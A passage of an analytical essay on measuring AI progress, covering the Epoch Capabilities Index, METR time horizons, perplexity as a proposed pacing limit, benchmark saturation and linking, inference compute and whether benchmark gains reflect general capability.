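The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an Epoch AI report that preceded Lewis's essay. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. For the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Each question in the mathematics index also had its own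 slope, which should reduce the distortion that Lewis describes.

Both sides can explain why the fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, so it never had to join results from old and new tests.

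The measured acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so some of it is probably real, at least in mathematics and programming. Its size is much less certain, because the three measures that show it rely on similar skills and each combines different kinds of tests. Running old and new models on one large set of questions, with the same mix of skills at every level of difficulty, would be a better test than adding another index. The dispute has little effect on METR's finding about Anthropic, which compares two years after 2024, but that finding still holds only if a point represents the same amount of progress in both years.

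### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A measure without test questions, such as *perplexity*, would avoid many of these difficulties. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should use it to compare models.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. If a model assigns every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 in natural logarithms and its perplexity is 2, as if there were always two equally likely next tokens.

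Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that they not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

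OpenAI's published data show another apparent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out parts of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Capability did not necessarily grow seven times as fast too. Lewis had already compared prediction error with reaction time in people. Reaction time has exact units and some connection with intelligence, but a person who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and we don't know where that floor is. If a model's loss falls from 0.75 to 0.70, it has removed a third of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a ninth if the floor is 0.30.

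Comparing losses between companies is even harder. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models have a total loss of 12 on the same sentence, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75. Developers could correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters, but they would also need to test their models on the same text.

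Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for predicting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but named three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

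The main weakness of perplexity as a measure of capability is that it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

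*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Vladimir Ivanov, 2026) measures this gap for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

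Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

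Perplexity solves part of Lewis's problem. Its units don't depend on an assumed curve or on a designer's choice of questions, so a fall of 0.01 is always the same improvement in prediction. But no one has shown that equal improvements in prediction produce equal improvements in anything people want to forecast.

### Forecasting without equal units

Many uses of these measures need only a consistent ranking. A government can tell which company is ahead, or whether freely available models have caught up with last year's best, without equal units. The ECI ranks models well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained an average of 81% of the variation in models' results.

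Lewis accepts the ranking and argues that people can often rank large gaps too. For example, the United States and North Korea clearly differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. Rough judgements like these could support a claim that one advance was much larger than another, but not that progress is 1.95 times as fast.

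Forecasters can't predict a date from a ranking alone. If a company releases one large upgrade as a hundred small ones, its best model climbs a hundred places instead of one, although the final model is the same. Forecasters therefore need a scale that measures distance, but equal distances on it don't have to mean equal gains in capability. To predict when a model will reach an ECI of 180, or a time horizon of one month on METR's tasks, they need only that indicator to keep following a predictable path.

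Forecasters can test that requirement, as Epoch AI did when it checked which curves best predicted later results. The ECI's past regularity is also evidence, because capability rose in a roughly straight line even though Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about release dates or computing power. Lewis cautions that designers write new benchmarks to suit the AI models of the day. If that practice helped produce the straight line, the trend could bend when the practice changes.

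Forecasting only the indicator also makes the dispute about 2024 less important, because a forecaster could be wrong about why the trend changed and still predict the right date for a one-month horizon. Even if sharper tests caused the bend in METR's chart, rather than faster AI progress, the steeper line is still the better guide to future horizons as long as new tasks resemble the recent ones.

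The drawback of this approach is that it forecasts something few people care about for its own sake. Ho and colleagues extended their line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which anyone can check then, but they admit that it is unclear what even a score of 3 means. Lewis thinks that forecasters can reasonably extend an indicator to a chosen threshold, but that the threshold is then the only thing connecting the indicator to the event.

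Measuring temperature posed similar problems for a long time. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates as they warm, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between, and scientists had no independent scale to show which was right. They improved their instruments and their theories together until they had one. Lewis hopes AI research might follow the same course, but points out that early scientists could check their thermometers against freezing and boiling water, while AI researchers have very few such fixed points.

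## What happens to a trend when its test changes or becomes too easy?

Extending an indicator several years ahead works only if a test can still measure it at the end, and few AI tests last that long. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 were *saturated*, meaning they no longer reliably separate the best models. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping test questions secret made little difference, but benchmarks that experts assembled lasted longer.

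A saturated benchmark can't measure further improvement, just as a thermometer that stops at 80°C can't show that water is still getting hotter. Anyone who extrapolates from the flat scores will wrongly predict no further progress. A forecaster has to switch to another test and work out how scores on the two tests correspond.

### Recognising saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The definition doesn't include reaching human level, because models can all beat people and still differ from one another. If the top scores are close together but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

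Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in the scores:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

Suppose the top model scores 95% and the fifth 91% on a test with 400 questions. The index calculates the standard error as if the test had 20 questions, the square root of 400, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. The standard error is then about 8 percentage points, R is 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points and the index is below 0.01, which falls in the lowest of the five saturation categories.

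The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends on a debatable choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated changed little. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it gives a high value to a test that every leading model fails equally badly. Such a test may still leave forecasters plenty of room to track a trend, unlike one that models have nearly solved.

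### METR's suite in 2026

Time horizons saturate differently because they have no maximum. METR's fitted curve extends beyond the longest task, so the estimated horizon can keep rising after models have solved nearly all the tasks. But fewer and fewer tasks then determine where the curve crosses 50% success, so small changes in the analysis change the estimate a lot.

METR released its revised suite of 228 tasks at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the suite as "nearly saturated". Of the 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

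Estimates become unstable near the test's ceiling, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for the model. In March, METR found that its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The error had tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak models, so it had also made progress look slightly faster than it was.

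In a note published that month, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The last column below shows how far each choice would move every later date in a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6 and assumes a doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Effect on later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 14 h 30 min | 1 month earlier |
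| After the correction | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 3 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3 months later |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 5 months later |

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on them. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few long machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 completed each of these in at least 86% of its attempts, while its predecessor completed each in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon.

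Errors in the human times also matter most at the top of the range. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the longest horizons too long. To adjust for this, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. METR stresses that the result is very rough, and for the leading models it could not rule out any reduction in horizon between zero and 60%.

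These adjustments affect the newest models much more than older ones, so they would make the trend less steep as well as lower its starting point. The table leaves out the further delay that the less steep trend would cause.

The choice of curve can move two forecasts in opposite directions. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At those extremes, models would need more than half a doubling extra to reach a given 50% horizon, but one doubling fewer to reach a given 80% horizon, the kind of threshold Kokotajlo used.

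METR says that most of its alternative results still fall within its confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. This is some reason to trust the intervals, but not to trust forecasts that start from the central estimate alone.

METR has since tried to extend the range of ability its test can measure. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models had to design a test of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this leave models plenty of room to improve, but they also change the mix of skills in the test, so a forecaster can't simply add the new results to the end of the old trend.

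### Linking an old test to a new one

To put results from two tests on one scale, researchers need something the tests have in common, either tasks that appear in both or AI systems that have taken both. Using such *anchors* to convert one test's results into the other's is called *linking*. The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through the models they share.

For time horizons, the simplest link is a straight line through the anchor systems' results:

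log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope, b, is 1, every horizon on the new test is the old one multiplied by the same number. A forecaster then must adjust the starting horizon but can keep the doubling time. If b is 1.2, each doubling on the old test corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the new one, so progress looks a fifth faster even though the models are the same.

METR's January revision seems to have stretched the scale in this way. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 to 131 days. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, the faster rate brings a one-month horizon forward by almost four months and a one-year horizon by almost eight. The essay *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant news in the revision and said growth of about tenfold a year suggested AGI within three years. METR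 explained the change by saying that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days for the revised suite still uses the original results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with no link between the two sets of tasks. GPT-4's horizon was lower on the revised tasks. If the earlier models' horizons would have been lower too, the actual long-run doubling time is shorter than 196 days.

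### Costa's audit

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The resulting paper, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, instead audits that data for 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with a cut-off of 12 August 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, which only their developers can download, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have compute estimates, but none has a time horizon in Costa's data.

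This matters for forecasts that convert computing power into capability, as the AI Futures Model does. These forecasts require an estimate of how much horizons lengthen as training compute grows, and Costa's data provide seven points for estimating this, none from 2026. If the relationship changed this year, the forecaster couldn't detect it. A forecast that extends horizons by release date avoids this problem but can't be used to calculate how a chip shortage would change the predicted date.

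The number of usable systems is probably somewhat higher than seven. According to its chart page, METR measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but Costa appears to count only results on the revised suite.

Costa also estimated the link between METR's original and revised suites, using seven systems with results on both. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found. The ends of the interval give 162 and 119 days. If the trend continues, again starting from 16 hours, systems would reach a one-year horizon in 37 or 27 months respectively, a ten-month difference due only to uncertainty in the slope.

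Much of the slope comes from two old models. METR's table of changes gives both results for seven systems: two versions of GPT-4 with original horizons below ten minutes, and five later models with original horizons of 56 minutes or more. A line through all seven has a slope of about 1.26 on those January figures (Costa used later data). A line through only the five later models has a slope of about 1.03, which would mean the scale had hardly stretched in the range where forecasts now start. Five points are far too few to establish this, and a slope of 1.2 would also fit them. Costa checked the result by leaving out one system at a time, which gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but if these are the same seven systems, every one of those fits still includes at least one version of GPT-4.

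More anchor systems would make smaller changes of scale easier to detect. Costa calculates that links this small have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 anchor systems, if they were as noisy and as widely spread as the present ones. An undetected 25% stretch of the scale would shorten a 30-month wait to 24 months, while a 10% stretch would shorten it by less than three months.

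Another comparison in the audit shows that more anchors would not settle everything. Six systems have scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. On a log-odds scale, which a logistic curve assumes, the slope is 0.976, as if the new test were harder by a constant amount. The slope is 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the percentages. The same six pairs of scores can therefore show almost no stretching or a near doubling, depending on the scale. Costa presents this as a stress test rather than a proper link because the two benchmarks don't measure quite the same thing.

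Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the data are equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources. The 52 results share tasks, human timings and a method of analysis, so a mistake in any of these could affect all of them. A forecaster who treats them as independent evidence will publish too narrow a range of dates. A mistake that lengthened every task by the same factor would do less harm than most, because it would barely change the doubling time.

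The audit has clear weaknesses. Costa wrote it alone and chose the 62 systems partly for an analysis of compute and time horizons, which helps explain why so much of the data comes from METR. Costa accepts that the percentages describe only this sample, not AI testing as a whole, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. The statistical method treats the old scores as exact, although they are as uncertain as the new ones. The audit also covers only public data, so developers may be able to make better-founded forecasts than outsiders.

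### How much computing power a model may use

Scores can also change when the model and the questions stay the same, because a model often does better when it can work for longer. *Inference compute* is the computing power a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured its effect for the UK's AI Security Institute.

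Their main experiment gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the researchers allowed five million tokens, while a typical published budget is 64,000. Models could submit up to 999 answers to each problem. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without telling the models whether each answer was correct.

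On several benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems), scores kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual size. Other benchmarks showed weaker gains. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

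The budget used for testing can change the forecast date. Suppose, as an invented example, that on a small budget last year's best model scores 40 and this year's scores 50, while on a large budget they score 45 and 70. If the threshold is 90 and scores rise in a straight line, the forecast is four years away on the small budget and less than ten months away on the large one. Testing last year's model on the small budget and this year's on the large one would show a rise of 30 points and give an even earlier date, but part of that rise would come from the extra spending.

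McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores at different budgets, and comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. The part of the curve that matters to a forecaster depends on the target. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost at most five times as much as human labour, so scores that cost more than that don't count towards it. The version of the experiment with feedback also favours the models, because they learn after each attempt whether they have found the right answer. A programmer can get similar feedback by running tests, but few people doing open-ended work can.

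### Keeping a trend comparable

Costa recommends choosing anchor systems before a test changes, so that they cover the whole range of scores and several families of models. Once the old test is saturated, strong models all get nearly the same score on it, so a link to the new test based on those scores gives no information about the top of the scale, where forecasts start.

Old models are also hard to retest. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original data, partly because companies had withdrawn some and partly because the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, so retesting 31 models one after another would take most of a year or longer, although METR could presumably run some in parallel.

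Costa proposes repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which a company can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. Because the models don't change, any rise in the whole panel's scores must come from the test, the software or the grading. METR made a similar comparison when it replaced the software that runs its tests, running five models on the same tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Most differences were small enough to be chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

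Such a panel would also supply many of the missing pairs of compute estimates and time horizons, because the open-weight systems in Costa's sample already have compute estimates. It would help less at the top of the scale unless the best open-weight models were as capable as the best closed ones.

Neither anchors nor a fixed panel can reveal a mistake that both versions of a test share. If METR's human timings are too long in both suites, the horizons from the two suites will match but still be wrong. Detecting the error would take a second organisation with its own tasks, human timings and analysis. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would alone need 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts in METR's original study took combined.

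## Does progress on measured tasks show progress in general capability?

Even if METR had plenty of long tasks, perfect human timings and a flawless link between its old and new suites, its chart would measure only how well AI does METR's tasks, nearly all of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Forecasting AGI from the chart also requires performance on those tasks to reflect ability at everything else.

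In psychology, a test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A written test on the rules of the road leaves out much of what makes a good driver, such as judging distances, and rewards some irrelevant skills, such as reading quickly. It may still help identify careful drivers, because careful people study for it. But if a driving school drills its pupils on similar questions, their marks will rise while their driving stays the same. A test that ranks people sensibly can therefore still give a misleading trend once they train for it.

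### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR's tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. One reason is that anyone who runs hundreds of tasks several times on every new model needs a program to mark the results.

Reinforcement learning, like automated benchmark scoring, needs a program that checks whether a model's attempts succeeded. A program that checks whether code works can therefore be used for both. No such program can check whether a research question was worth asking, and people may not know the answer for years. So the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train on, even if developers never train on the benchmark's own questions. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in 2024 may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers.

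Automatic grading can also miss faults that a person would notice. METR reported in March 2026 that many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, would not be accepted into the actual projects. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. If the share of passing solutions that are unacceptable stayed the same from one model to the next, the trend in scores would still show progress, but that share may change when models are trained to pass tests.

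### Tests of judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

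Both results could be true if the bar is lower than the standard at which a researcher would use the design, but Newsroom America doesn't explain where METR set it. A forecaster who counted useful designs would see no progress until the first one appeared, even though the graded scores show clear progress within a year.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

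*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic, measures how often a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs, chosen because researchers felt strongly about them and tended to agree. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would match the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 60%, and random guessing would match 50%.

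With 92 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 is probably worse than the researchers and only just distinguishable from guessing. A test this small could fail to detect a year's progress. It also can't show that a model's judgement is better than the researchers', because every disagreement with them counts as a mistake.

Performance on checkable and open-ended work can differ within a single evaluation. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

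### Trends outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the broadest check on whether software is a special case. It applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. METR used published scores instead of running new tests, and often had to estimate how long people would take to do the tasks.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
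| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The figures are from mid-2025, so the horizons are now far out of date, but the growth rates are still informative. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which counts against the idea that the trend on its own software tasks was a fluke.

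But exponential trends can differ greatly in speed. Over five years, an ability that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether AI's weak areas tend to catch up or stay behind.

A short time horizon on OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer from images of its screen, may reflect trouble with clicking more than trouble with planning. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR notes that this might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure.

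Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That would not mean the model could do a 17-hour job, because a question about a long film may take no more steps to answer than a question about a short clip. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison and recommends using time horizons only where longer tasks are harder for AI.

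The nine benchmarks also leave out most kinds of work. METR points out that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Weaknesses in vision

AGI has to match people across the whole range of abilities, so a forecaster also needs to know what models still do badly. Vision is one example. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. Errors in perception, such as missing a decisive detail or mistaking one object for another, caused 53% of the failures. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture implied but didn't show. Only 5% came from abstract reasoning, the kind of ability that text benchmarks have tracked most closely. This last figure is more informative than the share of visual errors, because a test made of pictures is bound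 to turn those up.

Stronger models have those weaknesses too. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, all eight models failed the same 16% of items in each of three runs, and the same 62% of counting items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the abilities but did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max, a Chinese model, at perceiving colour. The best score for recognising text in images was 45%. An index that averaged all these abilities would show steady improvement and hide the ones that had hardly improved.

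### The dispute over METR's tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One of Witkin's objections is that the tasks are unrealistic because they are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake, and never involve cooperating or competing with anyone else. In METR's original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

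That is a good reason to doubt that the horizons describe real work accurately, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, because METR found that models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others.

Witkin also suspects that models had already seen many of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have solutions available online. But excluding the public tasks from METR's revised suite made little difference to most models' horizons, with Opus 4.6 the main exception.

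The most serious complaint is about the human timings. METR had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, made by people it recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task, so most of them could earn more by working slowly. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

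METR gave Transformer no comment before it published the essay. But METR had already answered in its original paper that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, AI would within a decade be completing software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which would delay a forecast by a year if horizons double every 3.6 months and by almost two years if they double every seven months.

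Witkin replies, correctly in principle, that the errors may differ between short and long tasks, which would change the doubling time as well. Suppose that specialists would take as long as METR's recruits on a one-minute task but only a fifth as long on an eight-hour task, with the gap widening by the same factor at each doubling of task length. A doubling time of 4.3 months would then become 5.8 months, and seven doublings would take 41 months instead of 30.

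Nobody knows whether the real errors follow that pattern. METR (2026) acknowledges in Thomas Kwa's note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that top engineers would be faster than its recruits and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a quarter. But one of those conventions, counting failed attempts, would make the estimated task times longer, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours presumably takes more than six hours. METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

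Witkin's claim that proper confidence intervals for the human timings would be enormous is less well supported. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in those timings to the analysis, the intervals for models' horizons widened by only 14%. The reanalysis can't show how long other people would have taken, so it doesn't address the objection about METR's choice of recruits.

In a comment on the essay, Witkin also rejects the nine-benchmark comparison as independent support, because annotators guessed many of the human times and the other benchmarks have similar problems with realism. The trend for Tesla's driving system was the slowest in the comparison and the only one that didn't come from a benchmark. But one system is far too little evidence for a general rule, and driving differs from office work in many other ways.

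### From test scores to work

Field studies avoid unrealistic tasks by measuring people doing their own jobs. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI, although models were already improving quickly on software benchmarks. METR's February 2026 update found a modest speed-up, which METR considers an underestimate.

A study of programmers and a test of an AI working alone measure different things, so these results don't contradict the benchmarks. A programmer who uses AI has to explain the task, check the answer and fix mistakes, and someone who knows the project well may work faster without it. METR's time horizons compare AI with people who are new to the project. A model can therefore outperform newcomers on a benchmark well before it saves an expert time.

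Trends are also hard to measure with field studies, because the people, projects and AI tools can all change between studies. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot designed to avoid this problem. Participants all had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

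The pilot shows that a better model can make people faster at real technical work. It compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also has a result that a computer can measure to the second, which makes it a favourable case. Repeating the experiment with a task such as choosing a research direction would be more informative about general ability, but a person would have to judge the results.

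Data from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap between performance on tests and performance at work. A benchmark-based estimate puts the best model's 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam compares this estimate with the companies' own figures for tasks their employees assign. Naam's ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

A gap that large probably has several causes. One possible cause, which critics have suggested to Naam, is that the internal figures include impossible tasks, to which the 80% horizon is very sensitive. If more than a fifth of assignments at every length were impossible as described, even a perfect system would never reach 80% success and so would have no 80% horizon. Benchmark designers remove such tasks when they find them, whereas employees assign them without knowing. The internal horizons may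 therefore understate what the models can do, even though the benchmark horizons overstate how much of an employee's work the models can take over.

### How far the evidence reaches

The best argument for a general trend is that scores on different tests rise together, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can rank models well with a single number. Similar correlations in people are the main evidence for general mental ability.

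Correlations between abilities across AI models need more caution, because the models were released over several years and later ones had more computing power and better training. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Similarly, two AI abilities may have risen together only because developers were improving both. If developers concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, the correlation between these and other abilities could weaken, and scores in those fields would become a poorer guide to other abilities.

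Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Contamination can't explain this result, because no model could have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem. The result also shows that ability trained on problems with known answers can extend to much harder problems without known answers.

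A computer can check a proof, so even an impressive proof is evidence about ability on tasks whose results can be checked. Finding a proof may well take judgement about which ideas to pursue, and some of that judgement might carry over to other subjects. Results from *TASTE* and METR's evaluation design task suggest that much of it has not carried over so far.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that the gains extend beyond tests. If AI is the main reason the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast, it must be useful in real research, which includes a lot of messy, badly specified work. However, the assessment measured the resulting progress on well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence of how useful AI is to researchers than of how broad its abilities have become.

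Forecasters can infer from rising scores that AI is getting better at intellectual work whose results can be checked, including problems it has never seen. They can also reasonably infer that AI is improving at tasks that require judgement, though the evidence is weaker and doesn't reliably show how fast. The scores don't show that AI's weakest abilities are improving as fast as its strongest.

That last assumption matters most for the date, because a system that has to match people at everything won't arrive until its slowest-improving ability catches up. If two abilities each need seven more doublings, and one doubles every four months and the other every 20, the first will take 28 months and the second almost 12 years. Extending the faster trend therefore gives the earliest possible date for AGI, provided that neither rate changes. The slower rate could change a great deal if AI becomes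 good enough at AI research to work on its own weaknesses. AI research is much closer than nursing or management to the tasks that today's benchmarks measure.

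## How accurate have forecasts from capability trends been?

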